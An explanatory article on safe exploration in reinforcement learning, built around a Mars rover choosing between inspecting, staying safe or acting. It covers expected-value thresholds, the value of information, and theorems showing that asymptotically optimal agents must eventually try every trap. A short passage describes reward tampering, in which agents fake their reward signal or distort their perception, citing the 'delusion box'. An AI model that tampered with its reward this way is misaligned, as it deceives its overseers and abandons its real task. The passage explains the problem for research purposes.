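# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: when an agent gathers information, secures a safe state or pursues its goal despite risk

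## The choice facing an agent that does not know what is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting and observing the results. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn about an unknown environment without causing unacceptable damage. The agent has to find out which actions are dangerous, and the most direct way is to try them. This causes a delay if someone can repair the damage, but if nobody can, a single trial may end the whole undertaking.

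The usual example is a planetary rover. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) simulated one on a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover they had in mind, NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, could stand on a 45-degree slope but could climb only about 5 degrees without slipping, so it could drive down many slopes that it could not drive back up. Communication with Earth lagged by 16.6 minutes, and at top speed the rover could cover about 20 metres before new instructions arrived. Suppose such a rover stands on firm ground and its target, a rock outcrop, lies on the far side of an unmapped hollow.

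The people on Earth who planned drives for NASA's Spirit rover faced the same choice, although Spirit was not a learning agent. In April 2009 Spirit was driving toward a mound named Von Braun when its wheels broke through a dark layer of ground and sank into the soft soil underneath. According to the captions to NASA's *Spirit's Look Ahead After Sol 1866 Drive*, the team kept trying to drive until 6 May, gained a few centimetres, measured wheel slip above 99 percent, and then stopped until engineers could test manoeuvres with a rover on Earth. In January 2010 NASA declared Spirit a stationary science platform.

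A rover at the edge of the hollow can *inspect* first. It can photograph the slope from several points, or press one wheel into the soil before putting its full weight on it. Inspection takes time and energy, and is worthwhile only if some possible result would change what the rover does next. It can also miss a hazard. Spirit's cameras photographed the spot days before the rover became permanently stuck there, but the soft soil was inconspicuous under its darker covering.

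The rover can instead *secure* its position by staying on ground it knows to be firm or by going back there. This gives up progress, at least for now, but keeps its other options open. Moldovan and Abbeel compare it to a skier avoiding a valley with no lift back up. But how safe a place is depends on how long the agent has to stay there. Even after Spirit became immobile, its next task was to get into a position to survive the Martian winter, and a rover waiting on firm ground would have to survive the same winter.

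Or it can *act* on what it already believes and drive straight for the outcrop. If the slope is probably sound and the battery is running down, this may well be the best of the three options. The best choice depends on how likely the slope is to be sound, how much time and energy inspection would take, and how bad it would be to get stuck.

### The terms of the problem

Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here the rover's position and battery charge. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as driving one square east. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores the step, and a *policy*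 $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state or after each history.

An agent that looked only at the next reward would never cross a hollow to reach anything. What it tries to make large is the *expected return*, the average of all the rewards to come under its policy, with later ones counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \cdots\right]$$

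Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. It also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step. Discounting matters for safety because it limits how much a permanent mistake can reduce the agent's return. If the reward at each step is at most 1, a rover that gets stuck and receives no further reward loses at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This limit is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$, so a more short-sighted agent has less incentive to avoid getting permanently stuck.

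The rover does not know $P$. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over the worlds it might be in, which it updates as it makes observations. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's small grid worlds, each unseen square is equally likely to have any height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. From the start, a step east is reversible unless one particular unseen square has one particular height. The step is safe with probability 0.8 under this belief, although in the actual world the way back is either open or closed.

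Under *partial observation*, the agent may also be uncertain of its current state, because it sees only a noisy or incomplete sign of it, such as a picture of a crust that hides soft soil. It then has to plan using beliefs about both its state and how the world works, and finding the best policy becomes intractable in general.

A *trap* is a state, or a set of states, with poor prospects that the agent cannot leave. The floor of a steep crater is a trap even if the rover can still drive around on it. A slope that the rover can only descend is not a trap if the outcrop lies at the bottom. An agent can avoid harm at every step and still enter a trap. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) included in their rover tests a method that avoids every steep slope but does not check whether the rover can get out again.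 They warned that a rover using this method may get stuck where it has no safe move.

In an *ergodic* environment, an agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, so there are no traps. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, often the best possible one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a mentor as the reference, someone the agent can ask to demonstrate an action. The agent and mentor start from the same state, and each then continues from the states its own choices lead to. Some other definitions compare the agent with the reference only from the states the agent has reached. Under those definitions, a rover trapped at the bottom of a crater has no further regret, because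 no policy could do better from there.

### Ordinary exploration and its assumption

An agent that always takes the action it rates highest may never discover a better one, so standard algorithms make it try others. Epsilon-greedy, the simplest, takes a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and the highest-rated action the rest of the time. R-max assigns the largest possible reward to any action the agent has not yet tried often enough, which leads the agent to try it. After enough trials, R-max replaces this optimistic value with the measured one.

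Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that neither method tries to avoid danger. They add that more sophisticated exploration could do greater harm, since an agent that follows a bad plan consistently may get further into trouble than one that acts at random. Optimism, for example, makes the unvisited floor of a crater attractive. In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation, an explorer that earned a bonus for viewing uncertain terrain and had no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. By the end it had removed less than half as much uncertainty about the terrain as an explorer that had to keep a 98 percent chance of getting home.

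Ordinary exploration assumes that good performance later can make up for a bad start. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the forms this assumption takes. In simple problems where each choice stands alone, it is a limit on how bad any one reward can be. In MDPs, it is either a reset to a starting state at the end of each episode or the ability to reach any state from any other. Atari games and simulators meet these conditions, but a car that has killed someone cannot make up for it by driving well afterwards. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, most algorithms with proven limits on regret assume that mistakes are recoverable and essentially rely on trying every behaviour. Their proofs do not hold without that assumption.

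An agent can often learn about a danger without encountering it. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. The choice requires some knowledge of tigers, though very little. Similarly, a photograph of a slope is useful to the rover only if the rover's beliefs connect how ground looks with how it behaves. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the uncertain parts of their model depend on one another, which takes more computation. If what the agent learned in one place had no bearing on actions it had not yet tried, it could learn about each action only by taking it, and could not use inspection as a strategy.

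### A fixed objective

A *fixed objective* is a goal that the agent uses to judge every plan and does not treat as open to revision. The rover may be very unsure whether the slope will hold, but it is sure that its goal is to reach the outcrop, and all three strategies serve that goal. It stops to take photographs because a stuck rover never reaches the outcrop, not because safety is a second goal. An agent with a fixed objective therefore has a reason to avoid damage that would prevent it from reaching its goal, but it has no reason to steer around a fragile instrument left on the ground by an earlier mission unless the objective also counts the instrument.

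*Reinforcement Learning* describes two possible sources of reward, which the standard notation does not distinguish. The agent may compute the reward internally, by comparing its own picture of the situation with its goal, or the environment may send the reward as a signal. The distinction usually doesn't matter, because the same policies are best in both cases. It does matter once the agent can affect the signal or its own future goal.

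Suppose the rover's reward depends on a receiver that picks up a radio beacon at the outcrop. An agent that judges plans by its current goal scores each one by whether the rover will end up at the outcrop. It gives a low score to feeding the receiver a fake beacon. It also gives a low score to a plan that includes a software change after which the rover would be content to stand still, because it judges the plan by its current goal, not the one it would have after the change. An agent that maximizes whatever reward signal arrives considers only how high that signal will be, so it scores both plans highly. Amodei and colleagues cite earlier work on a "delusion box", an environment in which standard reinforcement learning agents distort their own perception to appear to receive high reward. Improperly influencing the source of reward in this way is called reward tampering.

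### From dual control to safe exploration

Control engineers studied this problem first. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced a controller with two tasks. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described them as "trial actions of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the machine to the required state. Like ordinary adaptive control, dual control learns from past observations, but it also takes account of what the present action will allow the controller to learn later.

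Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with about the smallest example possible. A system at position $x$ moves to $ax + bu$ plus some noise, where $u$ is the push that the controller chooses and the aim is to reach zero. The controller does not know $b$, the strength of its own push; it has an estimate $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If it simply treats the estimate as the truth, and effort costs nothing, it chooses $u = -ax/\mu$. If it minimizes the expected squared distance from zero after one step, it chooses

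$$u = -\frac{a\mu x}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which shrinks as uncertainty grows. Engineers call this "cautious" control. Put in some numbers: $a$, $x$ and $\mu$ all equal to 1, $\sigma^2 = 99$, and noise of variance 1. The confident push is $-1$, and the expected squared distance afterwards, leaving out the noise, is 99. The cautious push is $-0.01$ and brings that figure down to 0.99. But the confident push would have cut the variance of the estimate from 99 to 0.99, and the cautious one leaves it at about 98. The cautious controller has learned almost nothing, so at the next step it will hardly push either. With enough uncertainty it never learns and never acts, which the control literature calls the turn-off phenomenon.

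Planning one step further ahead fixes this. In Klenske and Hennig's example, the best first push under a two-step plan is nonzero, in either direction, because it makes the second push better. Even in this example the two-step calculation has no closed form, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) still describes the optimal dual controller as intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

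The phrase "safe exploration" was in use by 2008, when Hans and colleagues put it in a title. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues included it in a short list of concrete problems in AI safety and called it arguably the most studied of them. They argued that more work was needed for complex systems. The designers of a robot helicopter can program it to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because they know the few things that can go wrong. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the dangers for an agent running a power grid. Researchers still use the rover as a test case. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) tests its method on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain and certifies nearly three times as many safe states as the baseline. Its method never violates the safety constraint, while the baseline does so once.

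"Safe" refers to two different requirements in this literature. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort algorithms by when the agent has to be safe. Some algorithms aim to guarantee safety both during and after training, and typically limit the danger of each step. Others encourage safety during training but aim to reach the required level only once learning has converged, and usually limit the total danger over the whole run. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, include both requirements in their definition of the field.

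A rover that learns in a simulator may only need to be safe once training is finished, since driving into a simulated crater does no damage. If the rover learns on Mars, its mistakes during training can do real damage. Self-driving cars fall somewhere in between. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) notes that companies advertise fine-tuning their algorithms with data from cars already on the road, so part of the training relies on driving in public streets. Wachi and colleagues point to offline learning as one way to avoid harm during training. The agent learns entirely from recorded data and takes no actions while it learns, though the resulting policy can still fail in situations the recordings didn't cover.

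## How the three strategies compare in expected value

The rover at the edge of the hollow can compare its options by assigning a value to each outcome. Reaching the outcrop is worth 1, and getting stuck is worth $-L$, where $L$ includes the value of the work the rover could have done later. Staying on firm ground is worth $s$, because the rover can still study the rocks around it. The rover believes with probability $p$ that the direct route is safe. It can also inspect the slope, which reduces the total value by $c$. We first assume that the inspection is harmless and always gives the right answer.

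A rover that drives straight across gains 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise loses $L$. A rover that inspects will drive only if the slope turns out to be sound and will stay where it is if not, so it ends up with 1 or with $s$, less the cost of looking. The expected values are:

$$\text{act: } p - L(1-p) \qquad\quad \text{secure: } s \qquad\quad \text{inspect: } p + s(1-p) - c$$

Inspecting beats securing when $p > c/(1-s)$, and it beats acting when $1-p > c/(L+s)$. With $L = 4$, $s = 0.3$ and $c = 0.05$, the rover should stay put if $p$ is below about 0.07, inspect if $p$ is between 0.07 and 0.99, and drive across without inspecting only if $p$ is above 0.99. At $p = 0.5$, driving is worth $-1.5$, staying 0.3 and inspecting 0.6. Even at $p = 0.9$, inspecting is worth 0.88 and driving only 0.5.

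The lower threshold, which separates staying from inspecting, does not depend on $L$, because a rover with a perfect inspection never drives onto a bad slope. The size of the loss matters only when the rover might drive without inspecting. If $L$ were 100, the rover would need to be about 99.95 percent sure of the slope before skipping the inspection. If no inspection were available, the choice would be between driving and staying, and with the original numbers the rover should drive only if $p$ exceeds $(L+s)/(L+1)$, which is 0.86.

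Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold a treatment, order a test or treat at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is between them. The formulas for the thresholds include the test's reliability and its risk of harming the patient.

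### Dangerous, unreliable and slow inspections

A rover that presses a wheel into soft soil might break the crust and slide. Suppose the inspection causes the disaster with probability $r$. Its expected value falls to

$$(1-r)\,\bigl[p + s(1-p)\bigr] - rL - c$$

With $r$ at 2 percent, the range in which inspecting is best shrinks to between about 0.20 and 0.965. The lower end moves a long way because, near it, the 2 percent chance of disaster takes about 0.09 off the expected value, on top of the 0.05 that the inspection itself takes off.

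The rover can accept the most risk from inspecting at $p = 0.86$, where driving and staying are equally good and information is most useful. Even there, inspecting is not worthwhile if $r$ exceeds about 11 percent. With $r$ that high, the rover should drive if $p$ is greater than 0.86 and otherwise stay.

A larger penalty for disaster therefore makes a harmless inspection more attractive relative to driving, but makes a slightly dangerous inspection less attractive relative to staying put. At $L = 100$ the rover should refuse any inspection with a risk above about 0.6 percent. A designer who raises the penalty to make the agent explore more carefully may end up with one that does not explore.

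Inspections can also miss hazards, as Spirit's cameras did. Suppose the inspection is harmless but passes one bad slope in ten as sound. The rover should then inspect only if $p$ is above about 0.42, compared with 0.07 for a perfect inspection. If the slope is probably bad, many of the "sound" reports will be mistakes, and each mistake means a loss of 4.

The rover may also lose the opportunity while it inspects. For example, dust settling on its solar panels may leave it without enough power to reach the outcrop. If there is a 50 percent chance of this, and the rover falls back on $s$ when it happens, inspecting is best when $p$ is between about 0.14 and 0.91. At low values of $p$, this risk discourages inspection less than a 2 percent risk of disaster does, because losing the opportunity lowers the rover's payoff by only 0.7. At high values, it discourages inspection more, because the opportunity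 is almost certainly real and the rover loses a good deal of expected value by delaying.

| Kind of inspection | Stay put if $p$ is below | Drive without inspecting if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and always right | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Passes one bad slope in ten as sound | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 2 percent risk of causing the disaster | 0.20 | 0.965 |
| Even chance that the opportunity closes meanwhile | 0.14 | 0.91 |
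| Risk of disaster above about 11 percent, or no inspection available | 0.86 | 0.86 |

### The value of information

The *value of information* is how much more an agent can expect if it learns something before choosing than if it chooses now. At $p = 0.5$, a rover that knew the state of the slope could expect 0.65 and one that did not could expect 0.3, so knowing is worth 0.35, before subtracting whatever the rover gives up to find out. The value peaks at about 0.60 when $p = 0.86$, where the rover is most unsure what to do, rather than at 0.5, where it is most unsure about the slope. It falls to zero when the rover is certain about the slope's state. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course in engineering decisions, explains that an imperfect inspection can't be worth more than a perfect one, so these figures also limit what the rover should give up for a blurry photograph.

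The central result is that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. Write $e$ for a possible result of the inspection, $a$ for an action and $U(a)$ for its payoff. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(a)\mid e\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(a)\mid e\right]$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action after seeing the result, while on the right it has to pick one action for all possible results. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in the order of summing and maximizing, and that a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rules: if each state can have the rules that work best there, total income will be at least as high as under any single set of rules for the whole country.

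The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967, a year after Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* showed engineers how to calculate the value of information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) draws attention to an earlier, neglected version that Hosiasson published in 1931, and Frank Ramsey sketched another in notes he never published.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives conditions under which it is always permissible to gather evidence before choosing. The evidence must be true, gathering it must not itself lower the agent's utility, and exactly one of the possible results must hold in each possible world. The agent must also update by conditionalization, so that its new confidence in a claim equals its prior confidence in that claim given the evidence. Under these conditions, gathering evidence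 is strictly better than choosing immediately if there is some chance of a result that would leave the agent's original choice no longer among the best.

The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without more information, they should stay in, since going out is worth only 7 on average. If they learn that it is not raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go. If it is windy, they then get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had by staying in. But someone who can find out whether it is raining before deciding expects about 9.3 overall, because the gain from going out in sun outweighs the loss from going out in wind.

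### When looking first is a mistake

Each condition can fail. Ahmed and Salow count information as free only if getting it takes no money or time and rules out no other opportunity, so the theorem doesn't apply if the rover's battery runs down during the inspection. The rover then has to weigh the benefits of inspecting against the drawbacks, as in the calculations above.

Skyrms points out that looking must not change the thing in question or the options that remain, a condition that matters especially for physical tests. In his example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Similarly, a rover that tests a thin crust by driving a wheel through it breaks the crust.

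The agent must also expect to use the result sensibly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This prisoner would do better not to run the experiment. A rover with a known fault in the software that interprets its photographs has a milder version of the same problem.

Ahmed and Salow's main counterexample involves no such malfunction. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and can read its position only to within one. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the person becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. At every position, the glance leaves the person two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. Suppose two bets, one on odd and one on even,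 each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win. Before the glance, neither is worth buying. After it, the person always buys the losing one, and could have predicted this beforehand.

The example depends on the person not knowing exactly what the glance has taught them. Someone who knew that the glance had ruled out every position except 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that if the theorem depends on this assumption, it is not a platitude. The objection seems stronger for machines. A rover that logs "between 52 and 54" and has a correct model of its sensor can work out that the hand is at 53, so the realistic danger is that its model of the sensor is wrong.

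The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected value and assigns a single probability to each possibility. An agent with a risk-averse objective may have reason to turn down free evidence. So may an agent with imprecise beliefs, such as a rover whose designers can say only that $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.95. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules.

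### Why a safe position is worth more than it pays

The calculations so far treat $s$ as fixed, as if a rover that stays put has to stay for good. If it can leave later, firm ground is worth more than 0.3, because the rover may learn something while it waits. Economists worked this out for decisions about land. A developer who builds on a wilderness this year destroys it, but one who waits can still build next year, knowing more about what the wilderness is worth. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) introduced the extra value of keeping the choice open. It is usually called *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

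Suppose the rover cannot inspect the slope itself, but a satellite has an even chance of photographing it tomorrow and settling the question. Waiting a day costs 0.02, and $p$ is 0.9. Driving now is worth 0.5 and staying for good is worth 0.3, so a rover that compared only those two figures would drive. But if it waits and the photograph comes, it can expect 0.93. If no photograph comes, it can still drive and expect 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth

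$$0.5 \times 0.93 + 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.02 = 0.695$$

and the rover should wait. No dislike of risk enters into this, only expected value.

Without any chance of a photograph, waiting would have been worth 0.48. The difference, 0.215, is the quasi-option value. The satellite improves the rover's overall expected value by slightly less, 0.195, because without it the rover would have driven at once for 0.5 instead of waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the two quantities generally differ, but that the value of information in the whole problem sets a bound on quasi-option value, which in this case is a lower bound.

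The argument holds only if information can reach the agent while it stays safe. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which news about the consequences of development arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. A satellite provides this kind of information. Without one, a rover parked on firm ground learns nothing about the hollow by waiting, so its position is worth only the reward it earns there. The same is true of an agent that can learn only by acting, like Klenske and Hennig's cautious controller. Even an agent that could inspect safely may stop learning if it starts out too pessimistic. For example, a rover that wrongly puts $p$ at 0.05 will neither inspect the hollow nor attempt the drive.

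The case for waiting is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. Some of the conclusions change if the rover can go part of the way down, or a developer can build on part of the land, as Hanemann found in 1989. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognized, but that this does not hold when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Charging the battery while waiting also makes the rover's position more valuable, at least until the Martian winter.

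### Whether language-model agents make the trade-off

An agent that knows all these quantities can calculate the expected value of each strategy. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether agents built on a large language model (a program trained to produce text) weigh what they lose by checking against their own uncertainty. It used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and began with a version of the classic Pandora's Box puzzle.

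One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. It can commit to a box, which ends the game, or open one to check. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a low $\gamma$ makes checking expensive. Let $q$ be the probability that the leading box has the prize, and let $V_{\text{rest}}$ be what the agent can expect from the other boxes if that one is empty. Committing is worth $q$, and checking the leading box first is worth

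$$\gamma\,\bigl[q + (1-q)\,V_{\text{rest}}\bigr]$$

Since $V_{\text{rest}}$ is at most 1, checking is never worth more than $\gamma$, so the agent should commit whenever $q$ exceeds $\gamma$. Ding and colleagues give the optimal rule as committing in that case and checking otherwise. The rule for checking holds exactly for two boxes, where an empty box reveals where the prize is, but it can fail with more. If three boxes are equally likely and $\gamma$ is 0.4, committing is worth 0.33 and checking only 0.27, even though $q$ is below $\gamma$. The formula handles these cases correctly, and Ding and colleagues used it to compute the best play.

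In 100 games with three boxes, when the model had the probabilities in its prompt and could reason at length before answering, it followed the optimal policy in 94 percent of games and earned 0.625 on average, against 0.649 for perfect play. It followed the policy in 23 percent of games without the probabilities, and in 20 percent when it had them but could not reason before answering. In one of the games without reasoning, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and each check cut the reward to a fifth of its value. The best move was to commit to the second box immediately. The model instead checked the first box, then the second, and chose the third when the reward had fallen to 0.04.

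Real tasks rarely come with known probabilities. Calibrate-Then-Act estimates them separately and puts them in the prompt, and the model then chooses an action. Ding and colleagues tested this on 1,000 factual questions. The model could answer from memory or first retrieve a document, which reduced the reward for a correct answer. If retrieval leads to a correct answer 58 percent of the time and halves the reward, the model should retrieve only when its chance of answering correctly from memory is below 29 percent. Applying this rule requires a good estimate of that chance, and the model's own stated confidence was very inaccurate. A statistical correction fitted to other questions reduced the average calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029.

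The corrected estimates raised the model's average earnings only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293, but changed its choices more. The model now retrieved often when the discount for retrieving was small and seldom when it was large, whereas before it had responded only weakly to the size of the discount. Retrieving every time gave far more right answers than never retrieving, 58 percent against 23 percent, but earned slightly less after the discount.

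The other task was to write code that reads a data file in an unknown format. The model could run tests that each revealed one detail of the format, or run its code and see whether it worked. Both actions carried a penalty, and the relative size of the penalties varied. File names gave hints about the format, and Ding and colleagues trained a small separate program to estimate the probabilities of different formats from the name. It was right 67 percent of the time, which was close to the best possible accuracy because the researchers had chosen the formats partly at random.

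Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the discounted reward as the goal and no probabilities in the prompt, raised the model's average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. But the model learned to run a test before its first attempt at the code in every case, no matter how much testing and running code each reduced the reward. The same training with the estimated probabilities in the prompt reached 0.268 and produced a model that did adjust to these reductions. Its advantage was statistically significant only where running code reduced the reward no more than testing did. Where running code reduced it more, testing first was usually right anyway, so always testing first did just as well.

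Ding and colleagues conclude that ordinary training did not teach the model the link between file names and formats, although the training data contained it. For factual questions, they argue that long training would be more likely to make a model memorize particular facts than correct its general confidence. Training may also have failed because always testing first scores nearly as well as the flexible policy, so the model would gain little reward by changing. To do better, it would have to learn both the probabilities and how to weigh them against the penalties, with only one number at the end of each task as feedback.

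These tasks penalize inspection but include no disastrous outcomes. A wrong answer earns nothing, and code that fails can run again, so the experiments correspond to a rover for which $L$ is zero. They also cover only one small model. Still, one result is directly relevant to more dangerous settings. When Ding and colleagues replaced the estimated format probabilities with uniform ones, the average reward fell to 0.251, slightly below what ordinary training achieved without any estimates. When they changed the estimates to assign 95 percent probability to a wrong format, it fell to 0.203, lower than before any training.

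Overconfidence also lowers expected value in the rover example. Suppose the slope has a 90 percent chance of being sound. A rover that estimates the chance at 50 percent will inspect, which is also the right choice at 90 percent, so its error doesn't reduce its expected value. But if it estimates 99.5 percent, it will drive straight across, for an expected value of 0.5 instead of the 0.88 it would get by inspecting.

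## Why trying everything ends in a trap

In the earlier calculations, the rover could estimate how likely the slope was to be sound, and it could usually look before driving. Suppose an agent can do neither. It faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

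*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) used the same example to show that no learner can do well in every environment. There are two possible worlds and two actions, and each action leads to Heaven in one world and to Hell in the other. An agent that knew its world would collect a total reward of $T$ over $T$ steps. A learner has to choose before it knows which world it is in, so whichever action it picks, it collects nothing in one of the worlds and its regret there is $T$. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to $T/2$ in both worlds, but that still grows in proportion to $T$. Adding a third action that gives a guaranteed reward of ½ per step doesn't help either, since an agent that always takes it also falls $T/2$ short.

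An agent that maximizes expected value can simply take the action that suits the world it thinks more likely, or either action if it thinks the two worlds equally likely. But it can't have a guarantee that holds in both. Plaut and colleagues sort the ways of obtaining a guarantee into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. The first group includes definitions that count regret only from the states the agent has reached. Hutter proposed something of this kind. The fatal first choice would count as one wrong decision rather than $T$ lost rewards, because it seems unfair to blame an agent heavily for a choice it had too little information to make.

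### Acting optimally from inside a trap

The standard definitions come from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Write $h_t$ for everything the agent has done and observed before step $t$. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$ be the expected return of its policy from that point on in environment $\mu$, and $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)$ the best expected return that any policy could get from the same point, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a given class,

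$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this holds for the average shortfall:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

When chance is involved, the convergence must happen with probability 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them goes to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of an agent that is weakly but not strongly optimal. One lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its average shortfall from the best value goes to zero, but the shortfall is at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those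 steps.

Both definitions also start from the agent's own history, so an agent in Hell has a shortfall of 0 and counts as acting optimally. Lattimore and Hutter noted this and thought it an unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one leads to a large reward.

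### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned that last remark into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents with a guarantee that covers every *computable* environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any precision. This class is broad enough to include worlds with traps, worlds that never return to the same state, and worlds whose rules change at some arbitrary date.

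The theorem needs one assumption about the agent's true environment, called *No Heaven*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assumption is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. Single rewards of 1 can still occur infinitely often. The assumption rules out the case where the agent could safely stop exploring because it could expect nothing better.

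The *Try Everything* lemma follows from this. If a recognizable kind of situation keeps coming up, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, respond to it infinitely many times by carrying out any given computable plan of action for any given length of time.

A rover that keeps passing the same cliff illustrates the proof, which is by contradiction. Suppose the rover never drives off. Imagine a second world that is identical except that driving off the cliff brings maximal reward for ever. Because the rover never drives off, it observes the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the second world, the best available value at the cliff edge is close to 1, but the rover's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so the shortfall never closes. This contradicts the guarantee, which must hold in the second world because that world is computable.

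A few attempts would not be enough either. If the rover had driven off seven times and then given up, the argument would still apply to a world in which the eighth attempt brings the reward. Cohen and colleagues prove the lemma first for one-step plans and then extend it to longer ones by induction. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out permanently.

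The theorem itself takes one more step. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there is a plan, a number of steps and a recurring situation from which the plan would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan again and again. After $N$ separate attempts, the chance that the event has still not happened is at most

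$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, the chance that the event has not yet happened is 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and under 0.005 percent after 10,000, and it is zero in the limit. So every event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents: the event either happens or stops being accessible from situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

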